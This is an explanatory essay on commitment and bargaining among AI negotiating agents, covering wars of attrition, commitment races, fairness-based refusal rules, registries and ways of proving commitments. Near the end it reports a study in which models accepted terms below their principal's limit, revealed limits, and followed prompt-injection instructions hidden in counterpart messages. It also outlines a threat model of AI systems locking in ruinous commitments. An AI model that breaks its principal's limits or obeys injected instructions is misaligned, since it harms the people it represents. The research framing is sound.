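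Agents that sometimes meet copies but can't recognise them may do worse than either group. Suppose both sides use copies with the same settings in half of all talks, their types are independent in the other half, and no agent knows which case it is in. At z = 0.3, 19.5 per cent of talks end in impasse. A flexible agent sees only a 15 per cent chance that the other side is inflexible, because the other side may be a copy of itself. It is therefore willing to bluff for up to nine weeks instead of less than six, and the expected total falls to 0.65. If the agents could recognise copies, the total would be 0.73 with the same number of impasses, because flexible copies wouldn't spend time trying to outlast each other.

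All of this assumes that the inflexible copies demand 0.6. If they demand half and know both reservation values, they never clash with each other, however many there are. A vendor that makes half the default still risks clashes, because an agent that misjudges the other side's reservation value will ask for the wrong price. In the printer example, half means a price of €80. A seller's program that wrongly believes the buyer would pay up to €110 will ask for €85, and a buyer's program that insists on €80 will refuse. An agent that insists on half will also clash with one that insists on 0.6.

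Agents that always ask for half may still influence what others do. When Sanktjohanser adds such players to her model, the wasteful equilibria in which both types make the same demands disappear as inflexible players of every kind become rare, but can survive when inflexible players are common.

### One agent in several talks

A single negotiating program may also face several counterparts at once. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player who bargains with two others simultaneously. The central player is either inflexible with both or flexible with both, and everyone sees each concession. Once the central player concedes to one counterpart, the other knows that the central player is flexible, so the central player has to concede to that counterpart as well.

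In the two-player model, a party does better when the other side thinks it is more likely to be inflexible. When a central player bargains with two counterparts, a reputation that carries over between talks never helps the central player overall and can hurt it. The reputation matters only if one counterpart is more likely to be inflexible than either of the other players. That counterpart can wait at first while the other two try to outlast each other.

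The central player now has more to lose from waiting. Each week of waiting delays what it could collect from both talks by conceding, but a concession by the weaker counterpart would improve the central player's share in only one of them. To keep the central player waiting, the weaker counterpart therefore has to concede at a higher rate, twice as high if the two surpluses are equal. This makes the weaker counterpart's reputation grow faster. If the central player's reputation would otherwise fall behind, it has to concede to both counterparts at the start with some probability.

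Suppose a retailer's agent bargains with a large supplier and a small one over equal surpluses, and everyone demands 0.6. The large supplier is inflexible with probability 0.3, the retailer's agent with probability 0.15 and the small supplier with probability 0.1. The expected shares for flexible players, calculated from Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's formulas, are as follows.

| | Talks kept private from each other | Talks that everyone can see |
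|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent, total from both talks | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Large supplier | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Small supplier | 0.40 | 0.43 |

In private talks, the small supplier would concede to the retailer's agent at once with probability one third. When everyone can see both talks, the retailer's agent instead concedes at once with probability 0.13, even though it is more likely to be inflexible than the small supplier. If the agent doesn't concede at once, the large supplier waits about two and a half weeks before it begins to concede. The small supplier would gain more if more money were at stake in the talks with the large supplier.

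The retailer would lose the same 0.07 if all three probabilities of inflexibility were a thousand times smaller, because only the ratios between them matter. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove a similar result for any fixed ratios in which the central player's probability lies between those of its counterparts. They suggest the same mechanism helps small creditors who refuse to settle with an indebted government, but offer this as an illustration and do not test it.

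The central player can lose even when the talks are held one after the other and all three players are equally likely to be inflexible, because the prospect of the second negotiation affects how it behaves in the first. Hiding who conceded doesn't solve this problem. A counterpart who learns only that the other talks ended in a deal knows that at least one of the two parties was flexible, so it considers the central player more likely to be flexible than before. The central player may then have to concede immediately, even if it started with the strongest reputation of the three.

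This suggests that keeping deal terms secret may not be enough to protect a company whose software bargains with thousands of suppliers if those suppliers can find out that the deals exist. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser solve their model only for two counterparts, but they also simulate one case with three. In that simulation, the central player again loses and the weakest counterpart gains.

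## When does it pay to commit in full view of the other side?

In most of the models so far, neither side can tell at the start whether the other can concede. Finding out uses up much of the surplus, and an agent gains nothing from being inflexible. Both results change if an agent can show from the outset that it can't back down.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gave the classic argument for committing openly, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." At any price between the two reservation values, at least one party would accept worse terms if it had to, and the other knows it. Neither party can therefore secure a price just by insisting on it, but a party can secure one by giving up its freedom to accept worse terms.

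Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he just says this is his limit. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can only take the $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also noted that the seller could get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third party would get nothing from a sale at that price, so it would do better to take her money.

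Another of Schelling's buyers is closer to a hard-coded agent. He negotiates for a board of directors that has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. This arrangement helps him only if the seller knows about it. Otherwise, Schelling writes, it is a "needless surrender of flexibility".

### What a visible commitment is worth

Suppose two principals each decide whether to send a flexible agent or one hard-coded to demand a share α, which is more than half of the surplus. The agents can check each other's commitments when they meet, but by then both principals have made their choice. Two flexible agents split the surplus equally. A flexible agent that meets a hard-coded one accepts 1 − α at once, because holding out can't get it a larger share. Two hard-coded agents get nothing. This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight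 for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

Let p be the share of opponents that are hard-coded. A hard-coded agent gets α whenever it meets a flexible one, so its expected payoff is α(1 − p). A flexible agent's expected payoff is p(1 − α) + (1 − p)/2. The hard-coded agent's expected payoff is higher when p is below 2α − 1.

In the printer example, a demand of 0.6 is worth €24. A principal who hard-codes it gains €4 if the other agent is flexible, because she would otherwise get €20. She loses €16 if the other agent is hard-coded too, because a flexible agent would have accepted the remaining €16. The commitment therefore pays only if flexible opponents are more than four times as common as hard-coded ones, so p must be below 20 per cent.

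More principals will want to hard-code their agents if fewer than 20 per cent of agents are hard-coded, and some will want to switch back if the share is higher. The share therefore tends to settle at 2α − 1 (20 per cent when α = 0.6), where both choices give the same expected payoff. At that point, impasse occurs with probability (2α − 1)², and each principal's expected payoff is 2α(1 − α).

| Demand (α) | Share of agents hard-coded | Chance of impasse | Each principal's expected share |
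|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 64% | 0.18 |

If nobody could commit, each principal would get 0.5. The ability to commit leaves all of them worse off, although none can gain by giving it up alone.

Even so, visible commitments waste less of the surplus than hidden ones. Flexible agents give way immediately when they can see a commitment, so surplus is lost only when two hard-coded agents reach an impasse. If each side demands a share α, the share lost is (2α − 1)², or 4 per cent when both demand 0.6. In Abreu and Gul's symmetric war of attrition, where commitments are hidden, the loss is more than 2α − 1, or over 20 per cent for the same demands. But visibility also gives principals a reason to hard-code their agents. A lone hard-coded agent among flexible ones gets 0.6 if everyone can see that it can't concede, but no more than a flexible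 agent would if nobody can see this.

Principals who misjudge p can do much worse than the table suggests. Suppose two principals each believe that only a tenth of agents are hard-coded. Each then expects 0.54 from hard-coding a demand of 0.6 and 0.49 from staying flexible, so both hard-code the demand and get nothing. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, stresses that capable agents can still end up in a conflict despite the harm it does them. If they are uncertain about each other, the risk can look worth taking beforehand.

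The demand in the table is also fixed. A flexible agent that accepts 0.4 because the alternative is nothing would accept 0.1 for the same reason. If a fifth of all agents demand 0.6 and the rest are flexible, a principal who also hard-codes 0.6 expects 0.48, but one who hard-codes 0.9 expects 0.72. Neither gets anything from the hard-coded opponents, so the larger demand loses no additional deals. Demands and impasses will therefore rise unless flexible agents sometimes refuse.

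### When flexible agents sometimes refuse

Let q be the probability that a flexible agent gives in to a hard-coded one. If it doesn't, the talks fail. A principal who hard-codes her agent now expects αq(1 − p). If she sends a flexible agent that always gives in to hard-coded ones, she expects p(1 − α) + (1 − p)/2, as before. Hard-coding pays only if

q > 1/(2α) + p(1 − α) / (α(1 − p)).

When the demand is 0.6 and there are no other hard-coded agents, committing is worthwhile only if q, the share of flexible opponents who accept, is above 0.83. If a tenth of opponents are hard-coded, q has to be above 0.91. A small commitment like this therefore stops being worthwhile if one flexible opponent in five refuses.

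A larger demand can be refused more often and still be worthwhile. With no hard-coded opponents, a demand of 0.8 is worthwhile if q is above 0.63, and a demand of 0.9 if q is above 0.56. If flexible agents refused every demand equally often, the largest demand would earn the most. But in the ultimatum-game studies that Albayaydh and Zhao cite, language models tended to reject low offers, so they would probably refuse a demand of 0.9 more often than a demand of 0.6.

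A bargainer may also fail to keep its own commitment. In Crawford's 1982 model, bargainers commit before they know how much they would lose by backing down, and even rational bargainers can reach an impasse. Ellingsen and Miettinen showed in 2008 that if making a commitment slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff and commitments sometimes fail, both sides will attempt them, and talks will break down whenever both succeed.

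### Why the order matters

If one principal can see the other's commitment before choosing its own, the two sides avoid making incompatible commitments. A buyer who learns that the seller's agent can't accept less than 0.8 of the surplus will send a flexible agent and take the remaining 0.2. The split is unequal, but none of the surplus is lost.

Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both parties know each other's reservation values, the first to make an offer with these words wins, because the other can only accept or reject it. If only some people can bind themselves this way, and everyone knows who they are, those people have the advantage over everyone else.

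Schelling then supposes that the parties bargain by letter. A commitment binds its author as soon as he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign and their letters cross, there is no sale, so each party must allow for the chance that the other has already signed. Schelling notes that a party who can't receive messages may benefit, because no commitment by the other side can deter him, and the other party knows that only her own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

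The same problem arises with software if checking a commitment takes time. Suppose each principal hard-codes a demand of 0.8 at a random moment over ten days, unless she has already found out that the other has done so. If finding out takes a day, the commitments collide 19 per cent of the time, and each principal expects about 0.41. A principal who instead commits at the start expects 0.72, because her commitment collides only if the other commits within the first day. But if both commit at the start, their commitments always collide.

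Cutting the time needed for a check to an hour would reduce accidental collisions to less than 1 per cent, but principals would still gain by committing early. When both hurry, each commits without having seen the other's choice, so they are playing Chicken again.

When two commitments conflict, both parties want to end the stalemate but disagree about how. If the printer's seller has hard-coded €84 and the buyer €76, each wants the other's program changed. Schelling warns that the two may be unable to cooperate even though both would gain. If the principals can still rewrite their programs, they may end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

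Schelling thought that people and nations had no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Most of their methods were ambiguous or unreliable, and the fear that both sides would commit to incompatible demands discouraged their use. Software removes some of the practical obstacles, but not this risk.

### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments and lock in disastrous ones. His argument concerns what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and disregard how their options came about. Such an agent is a coward, in his terms, because it gives in to a credible commitment when the alternative is worse. It is also a bully because it makes commitments of its own whenever it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the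 others do.

In this argument, a commitment comes first if the other side takes it into account when choosing its own, regardless of which was made earlier. An agent that can predict another's behaviour may learn of a commitment long before the two meet, and adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much about what others might do. But choosing a good commitment takes thought, so agents may bind themselves before they understand enough to choose well.

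In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems both resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war.

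The two standards can differ widely even in simple cases. Suppose two firms are dividing €100, but the second can use no more than €50. The Nash solution gives each firm €50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about €67 and the second about €33, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could get. If the first firm insists on €67 and the second on €50, there is no deal, even though each demand follows from an established theory of fairness.

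Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early works against the thinking that capable systems would need to foresee this and choose a better commitment. He answers the objection that people rarely ruin each other with threats by arguing that people can seldom bind themselves completely, whereas an AI system might only need to change its own code. As an example, he describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. He does not claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he is unsure how serious the problem is.

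The principals who configure today's commercial negotiators can make the same mistake, even though the negotiators don't rewrite themselves. A seller who hard-codes a price of €105 before learning that the buyer will pay at most €100 will lose the sale, even if his agent is otherwise flexible.

### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written about decision theory, thinks that races to commit first occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. If someone demanded $6 out of $10 and he considered $5 fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other party would then get slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for half.

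This is the threshold from the game between principals. With no other hard-coded agents, a demand of 0.6 is worth making only if q, the probability that flexible agents give in, is above 5/6 (1/(2 × 0.6)). Yudkowsky's rule keeps q just below the threshold for every demand above half, so none of those demands is worth making.

| Demand | Accept with a probability just below | Flexible agent's expected share | Its share if it always accepted |
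|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The response depends only on the size of the demand, so committing first brings no advantage. This response also does much less damage than flatly refusing to accept less than half, because most unfair offers still lead to a deal. Where a collision is worse than no deal, an even smaller chance of refusal is enough to remove the advantage of committing. For example, in a game of Chicken, a driver might get 5 if only the other swerves, lose 100 in a crash, and get 2 from a fair outcome. If the other driver swerves 97 per cent of the time, committing to drive straight is worth less than 2 on average.

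But an agent that refuses a hard-coded demand of 0.6 does worse in that negotiation than if it had accepted the remaining 0.4. A policy of refusing helps only if other principals know about it in advance and some of them decide not to hard-code their agents as a result. Others may not react, perhaps because nobody has updated an old program. Against a demand of 0.6, an agent that follows the policy gets 0.5 from principals who are deterred and about 0.33 from those who aren't, compared with 0.4 from all of them if it always gives in. It therefore gains if the policy deters more than 40 per cent of the principals who would otherwise have hard-coded that demand. In general, the required share for a demand of α is 1 − α, so refusing is most clearly worthwhile against the greediest demands. For a demand of 0.9, the required share is only 10 per cent.

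This calculation assumes that a refusal leaves the other side with nothing. In a market, a seller may be able to try another buyer. Suppose finding a similar one takes a week, during which the surplus shrinks by a tenth. If every buyer accepts her demand for 0.6 five times out of six, she expects 0.59, so the refusals no longer deter her. To deter her, buyers would have to accept no more than one time in three. Refusing that often would be expensive for them unless they could easily find another seller.

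### Who decides what is fair?

Yudkowsky's rule requires a view of what each side ought to get, and the two sides may honestly disagree about that. A seller who asks €85 for the printer because she overestimates the buyer's limit may think she is asking for half the gain. The buyer sees a demand for 0.625 of it and accepts with a probability just below 80 per cent. About one sale in five therefore fails, although neither side was trying to take advantage of the other. That is still much better than if both had insisted on what they considered half, because then no sale would ever happen.

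Yudkowsky had already addressed such disagreements in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He advises accepting a bargain you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would in one you consider fair. Suppose you think 12 points each is fair, while the other side honestly believes it should get 13 and you should get 11. If you agreed to that, others would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor them. But you could safely agree to a deal that gives you 10 and them 11, because they would get one point less than the 12 you consider fair. Both sides would still do better than the 8 each they would get without cooperating.

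Yudkowsky adds that the other side's alternatives also matter. A seller who considers a price unfairly low might agree to sell only half as many goods at that price. This doesn't deter a buyer who can get the same offer from another seller and so buy all the goods at the low price. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the idea by giving each player its own "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not regard itself as exploited.

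DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough to stop commitment races. He sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to settle on the same idea of a fair demand, and he notes that either side can use the argument for refusing high demands against the other. Suppose a seller believes that a fair split gives her 0.6 and the buyer 0.4, but the buyer insists on 0.5. By Yudkowsky's rule, she should accept with a probability just below 0.8, so that the buyer expects slightly less than 0.4. Each side's refusals are meant to push the other toward its own idea of a fair split.

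The arithmetic doesn't favour either of these policies over the other. An equal split is a natural compromise when the parties are in identical positions, but it is less obvious when they aren't, as with the two firms dividing €100. Each side also wants the other to take its policy into account first. The race to commit may therefore continue with refusal policies instead of demands, although the two sides now lose only some of their deals over a small disagreement.

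### Is the problem easy for a sufficiently capable AI?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no need to rush, because it only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, and it can delay looking for as long as it likes. Since it expects the other side to reason the same way, it will choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other side's.

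The essay also proposes a rule to keep small misjudgements from causing large losses. If two parties each commit to taking 49 per cent of a pie, there is no conflict. If each asks for 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each ends up with 47 per cent. Their demands overlapped by two percentage points, and together they lose 6 per cent of the pie, whereas two hard-coded agents would have lost all of it.

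The second part of the penalty leaves whoever creates a large overlap worse off. Without it, each party would only cut the other back to 49 per cent, and asking for 70 per cent would carry no risk. A party that did so would get all of it from an unusually modest opponent and would still end up with 49 per cent against anyone else.

The author soon became less confident, and described a potentially fatal flaw in a note from April 2025. Suppose an agent makes an exception and yields to any opponent that became immovable without knowing about the exception. If many agents do this, blindly becoming immovable is a winning strategy again, even though the exception can't have encouraged any opponent that didn't know about it. The author still thinks the graded penalties could stop a small overlap from escalating, but no longer claims that avoiding the race is easy.

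DiGiovanni also expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are too weak. An AI system may be very good at other problems, including ones where everyone agrees on the best joint outcome, and still be bad at avoiding conflict. Developers might also give early systems poor commitments that later ones can't undo. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that developers can't safely leave the solution to the systems themselves. Making each system faithful to its principal doesn't remove the danger, since two faithful systems can still make incompatible demands.

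### Making commitments wait

Another proposal would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, so that the parties can find out whether their commitments conflict while they can still withdraw. It relies on a shared registry that records when each commitment arrived.

Suppose the seller of the printer registers a demand of 0.6, and a second later the buyer registers the same demand without having seen hers. The demands become binding only after a minute. Before then, each side submits a sealed final decision to keep its commitment or withdraw it. Because the buyer registered second, he may make his decision depend on hers, and he chooses to withdraw if she keeps her commitment. She keeps it, so when the registry opens the decisions, her demand stands, his lapses, and the printer sells for €84.

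The decisions have to stay sealed because a seller who could announce early that she would never withdraw would have a reason to race to do so. Under the proposed rules, anyone who learns of a final decision too soon can cancel the commitment. Only the later party may make its decision depend on the other's, which lets it yield safely. Programs that respond to each other's code can use much richer conditions.

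If both sides follow these rules and each is equally likely to come first, each expects half the surplus, whatever the value of α. That is slightly better than the 0.48 that principals expect in the original game when α is 0.6, and far better than the 0.18 when α is 0.9. The delay also gives them time to check whether their commitments clash and to look for a deal that both prefer. But whoever registers first still gets α, so a firm with a faster connection could always register first, and its counterparts might then prefer not to use the registry.

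The later party may also refuse to withdraw, either hoping the other will back down or to build a reputation for never yielding. The scheme fails if agents can easily make binding commitments elsewhere, so nearly everyone has to use the same registry. The scheme's designer considers achieving that the hardest part.

Schelling described a simpler gatekeeper in a footnote about two drivers who both want the right of way. The first to become fully and visibly insured wins, because he no longer has a reason to avoid an accident, and no company will then insure the other driver. A registry could likewise reject any demand that is incompatible with an earlier one. It could record what each agent committed to and when, but it would still need proof that the agent's owner couldn't change the program afterwards.

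## How can an AI negotiator show that it will not move?

Suppose the seller of the printer wants the buyer to believe that her program will never go below €84. She has to convince him of four things: the program with the €84 floor is the one negotiating, it can't concede, she can't replace or overrule it during the talks, and she fixed the floor before he made a commitment of his own. If he doubts any of these, he may hold out for a lower price.

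The seller's proof doesn't have to be perfect, but larger demands need stronger proof. If the buyer gives in to a demand for a share α of the surplus, he gets 1 − α. If he refuses, he gets nothing when the commitment is real and half the surplus when it is a bluff, assuming the seller then drops it at once and the two split the surplus equally. He therefore does better to give in if he thinks the probability that the commitment is real is above 2α − 1, which is 20 per cent for a demand of 0.6, 60 per cent for 0.8 and 80 per cent for 0.9. A buyer who is 90 per cent sure of each of the four claims, and whose doubts are independent, is 66 per cent sure of all four, which is enough for a demand of 0.8 but not for one of 0.9.

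### Is this the program that is running?

The seller could publish her program's source code but run a different program. The two are easy to compare with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. The buyer can compute the hash of the published code himself, but he has to rely on the seller's computer for the hash of the running program, and she could make it report a false one.

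With hardware attestation, a chip computes the hash while it loads the program into a protected part of memory, then signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The buyer has to trust the manufacturer instead of the seller. Security researchers have broken the protection on several such chips, so attestation suits a €100 printer better than a contract worth millions. Attestation also covers only what the chip has loaded. If the program sends each offer to a language model on another company's servers, that company would have to attest to its model as well.

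A third-party auditor can inspect the code without publishing it, which helps if the code contains trade secrets. But the auditor can vouch only for the code that was running on the day of the inspection, and usually works for the party that wants the certificate.

The Agent2Agent standard does not solve this problem. Albayaydh and Zhao note that, by design, it keeps each agent's internal state hidden from the others. The standard's latest version has signed "Agent Cards", which describe what an agent can do and make it harder to impersonate. A signed card lets a buyer be confident that he is dealing with the seller's agent, but it doesn't show the lowest price the agent would take.

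### Can the program concede?

A few lines of code that reject every price below €84 are easy to check, but a longer program may not be. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that, because of Rice's theorem, no method can work out what every possible program will do. Formal checks can also fail when someone rewrites the same program slightly differently. But the seller chooses the program and wants the buyer to understand it, so she can keep it simple. The buyer can treat any program he can't follow as one that might concede.

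Publishing a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is much less useful. Lin and colleagues describe them as millions of opaque parameters from which another agent can't read a policy. A buyer could test the network on thousands of messages, but one he hasn't tried might still make it give in.

A published prompt is also weaker proof than published code, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a refusal in one conversation and a concession in the next. If each message independently has a one per cent chance of winning a concession, a persistent buyer has a 63 per cent chance of getting one within a hundred messages. Publishing the prompt may even help the buyer, who can privately test messages on the same model and prompt until one works.

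*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how well language models follow a principal's instructions. It tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 1,435 simulated negotiations each, on subjects including refunds, medical bills and private sales. The principal told the agent never to accept an offer below a set limit, and often to ask before accepting one below a higher threshold. The other side followed a script.

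Two very small models accepted terms worse than the limit in 13 and 26 per cent of negotiations, and the rest did so in 6 per cent or fewer. The models were worse at following changes to the limit. When the principal tightened it partway through, 15 per cent of later agreements fell short of the new limit. The models were also vulnerable to prompt injection. When the other side's messages contained hidden instructions to disclose personal details or accept an offer, the models followed them in 5 to 57 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model.

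These results don't settle how the strongest current models would behave. Liu tested none of the leading companies' proprietary models, and ran the open ones with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. But the differences between models in this test were large, so a buyer deciding whether to hold out needs to know how the particular model he is negotiating with behaves.

A limit in code is more reliable. A software guard that checked binding actions removed nearly all unauthorised agreements on the one model where Liu tried it. If the seller publishes such a guard and proves that it is running, the buyer doesn't need to understand the language model.

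The guard didn't read the models' messages, so it couldn't stop them from revealing their limits. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed their limit more often than they accepted terms below it, and one model revealed it in 80 per cent of negotiations. Liu tested the effect of revealing a limit with a rule-based agent that normally captured 70 per cent of the gain available above its principal's limit. When he added one sentence stating the limit, the agent captured none of that gain, because the scripted counterpart offered exactly the limit and refused to go higher. This is a worst case, because today's language models often fail to exploit such information.

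Publishing a negotiating program's code also reveals its floor. If the printer seller's program can go down to €60, her reservation value, a buyer who reads the code will offer €60. Transparency therefore helps her only if the program's floor is above €60.

A record of past conduct can support the claim that a program won't concede, without revealing its code. An agent that concedes in 1 per cent of talks would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 in a row without conceding. But the record is useful only if the same program is still running and earlier counterparts tried as hard to move it. Someone other than the seller also has to keep the record, since she could leave out the talks in which her agent conceded.

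### Instructions the other side cannot see

In most talks the buyer will see none of this evidence. Economists have studied the same situation with human agents, whose contracts with their principals are usually private. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) concludes that, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes, a hidden contract cannot commit a principal if two conditions hold: everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to work for a principal, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

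Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. Terms that a principal includes only to motivate an agent or share risk may then also commit the agent as a side effect. A shop might similarly limit the refunds its chatbot can grant, to prevent fraud. Customers have reason to believe in that limit even if they can't see it, because the shop would want it anyway.

Even where Katz's negative result holds, hidden instructions may still matter, because a game may have more than one Nash equilibrium. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer makes either a low offer, keeping $5 and giving the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who negotiates for herself will accept the dollar, so the proposer makes the low offer. But she could hire an agent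 on a tough contract, which pays the agent only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. If the proposer sees this contract, he makes the high offer.

Now suppose he sees that she has hired an agent but not what the contract says. It might be a weak contract that also pays the agent for accepting a low offer. The high offer brings him $1 for certain, while the low one brings $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. He therefore makes the high offer if he thinks the contract is at least 80 per cent likely to be tough. In some equilibria he thinks it is that likely and she hires an agent with a tough contract, while in others he doesn't and she hires nobody.

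Koçkesen and Ok consider the equilibria with the tough agent more reasonable. Hiring an agent costs money, and nobody would pay one to accept the dollar she could have accepted herself, so the proposer should infer that the contract is tough. This argument is weaker for AI negotiators. A firm may use one just because it is cheaper than a human, and then the proposer can infer little about the AI's instructions from its presence.

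*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations where hidden delegation helps the principal. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent instructions or incentives, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely the other side is to see the arrangement. Koçkesen and Ok's figures can illustrate the effect of that likelihood. Suppose the responder has already decided to use an agent, and the proposer may see her contract before making his offer. If he makes the low offer whenever he can't see the contract, a tough contract brings her $5 when he sees it and nothing when he doesn't, while a weak one always brings her $1. The tough contract is then better for her if the chance that he sees it is above one in five. If he makes the high offer whenever he can't see the contract, the tough one is better however small that chance is. So when the chance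 is above one in five, she will always choose the tough contract, and a proposer who works this out will make the high offer even when he can't see the contract.

People don't necessarily reason this way. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an ultimatum-game experiment in which responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate whose contract the proposer couldn't see. Proposers thought the delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a low offer. Users of AI negotiators may face the same problem if counterparts expect language models to be agreeable.

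Proposers may also lie about who made the offer. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), a proposer could leave the offer to a third party, or make it himself and claim that the third party had made it. The responder couldn't check, and a significant number of proposers made the false claim. A seller who writes "my software won't let me go lower" is making a similar claim.

### When the principal can change her mind

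A hard-coded floor commits the seller only if she can't remove it. She will want to remove it if the buyer's final offer is €76, because selling at that price leaves her €16 better off than not selling. Even if only her software vendor can change the floor, she could pay the vendor €5 to do it and still be €11 better off. A buyer who expects this has no reason to offer €84.

*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) analyses this problem in another game with a low and a high offer. The responder gets 1 from the low offer, 3 from the high one and nothing if she refuses. Before the game, she and a third party sign a contract that can make it worthwhile for her to refuse a low offer. The result depends on who can see the contract and the offer, and on whether she and the third party can later change the contract.

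| Contract between responder and third party | Offers possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Proposer sees it, and nobody can change it | High |
| Proposer doesn't see it, and nobody can change it | Low or high |
| They can change it, and the third party sees the offer | Low |
| They can change it, but the third party doesn't see the offer | Low or high |

Suppose the responder owes the third party a fee, which he cuts by 1 if she refuses the offer. A low offer is also worth 1 to her, so she loses nothing by refusing it. But if the third party can see that the offer is low, he and the responder both gain by changing the contract. He could cut the fee by 0.5 and let her accept the offer, which would leave each of them 0.5 better off than if she refused. The proposer expects this and makes the low offer.

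If the third party can't see the offer, he doesn't know why she is asking. She would want the same reduction after a high offer, which she would accept anyway, because she would keep more of the money. He therefore turns her down, and her threat to refuse a low offer remains credible. The seller's vendor might also be hard to persuade if it couldn't see the talks and lost money whenever it lowered the floor unnecessarily. But in a second game, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, Gerratana and Koçkesen find that the contract has no effect once the parties can change it.

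Other obstacles to renegotiation can preserve a commitment. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics) models a seller whose intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its own contract. Renegotiating takes time, and this delay preserves part of the commitment. The seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough. *Credible Delegation* (Corts and Neher, 2006) shows that a principal who delegates to several agent firms can commit even if the contracts are hidden or renegotiable, but only if the firms have separate owners.

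A market's operator could also lock principals out so that they can't change their agents' instructions, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, but the agents themselves could still concede.

Contracts enforced by code can remove the need for a trusted operator. They are programs on a shared ledger that hold money and release it only under fixed conditions. The seller could lock up a deposit that the program destroys if she sells the printer for less than €84. A deposit of €24 is enough, because any lower price would gain her less than that. A deposit of €10 wouldn't be, since selling at €76 would still leave her €6 ahead. A payment to the third party could release Schelling's buyer from his bet, but nobody collects a destroyed deposit, so there is nobody to pay for the seller's release.

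*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models commitments of this kind, where conceding is costly but not impossible. In this model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. A deposit works only if the ledger records the real price, but the parties could record a sale at €84 while the seller quietly returned €8 in cash. The owners of some of these programs can also rewrite them, so the buyer has to check for that.

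### Proving which commitment came first

A hash can also date a demand. The seller combines her demand with a random number, posts the hash of the two on a public ledger, and reveals both later. Anyone can then confirm that she had chosen €84 by the time of the posting. Without the random number, the buyer could find her price by hashing every likely price. Albayaydh and Zhao include this method in a message format for auctions, to stop bidders from changing their bids late.

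The seller could cheat by posting hashes for €70, €77 and €84 and revealing only the one that suits her. The ledger therefore has to limit each party to one commitment per sale, which requires a way to identify the parties. A hidden commitment also can't influence a buyer who hasn't seen it. If he locks in €76 after she posts her hash and before she reveals the price, she can prove that she committed first, but there will still be no sale.

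In Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), people playing as responders in an ultimatum game could credibly commit in advance to rejecting certain proposals. They took less advantage of this option than theory predicts.

### What researchers have built and tested

Albayaydh and Zhao's message-checking layer is part of what a verifiable negotiation would need. They tested it on two small language models that had to divide two goods, with 30 negotiations per model in each condition. With a fixed message format alone, the models reached a deal every time. Adding the checks made efficiency, the share of the possible joint gain achieved, more consistent. Its standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for one model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the other.

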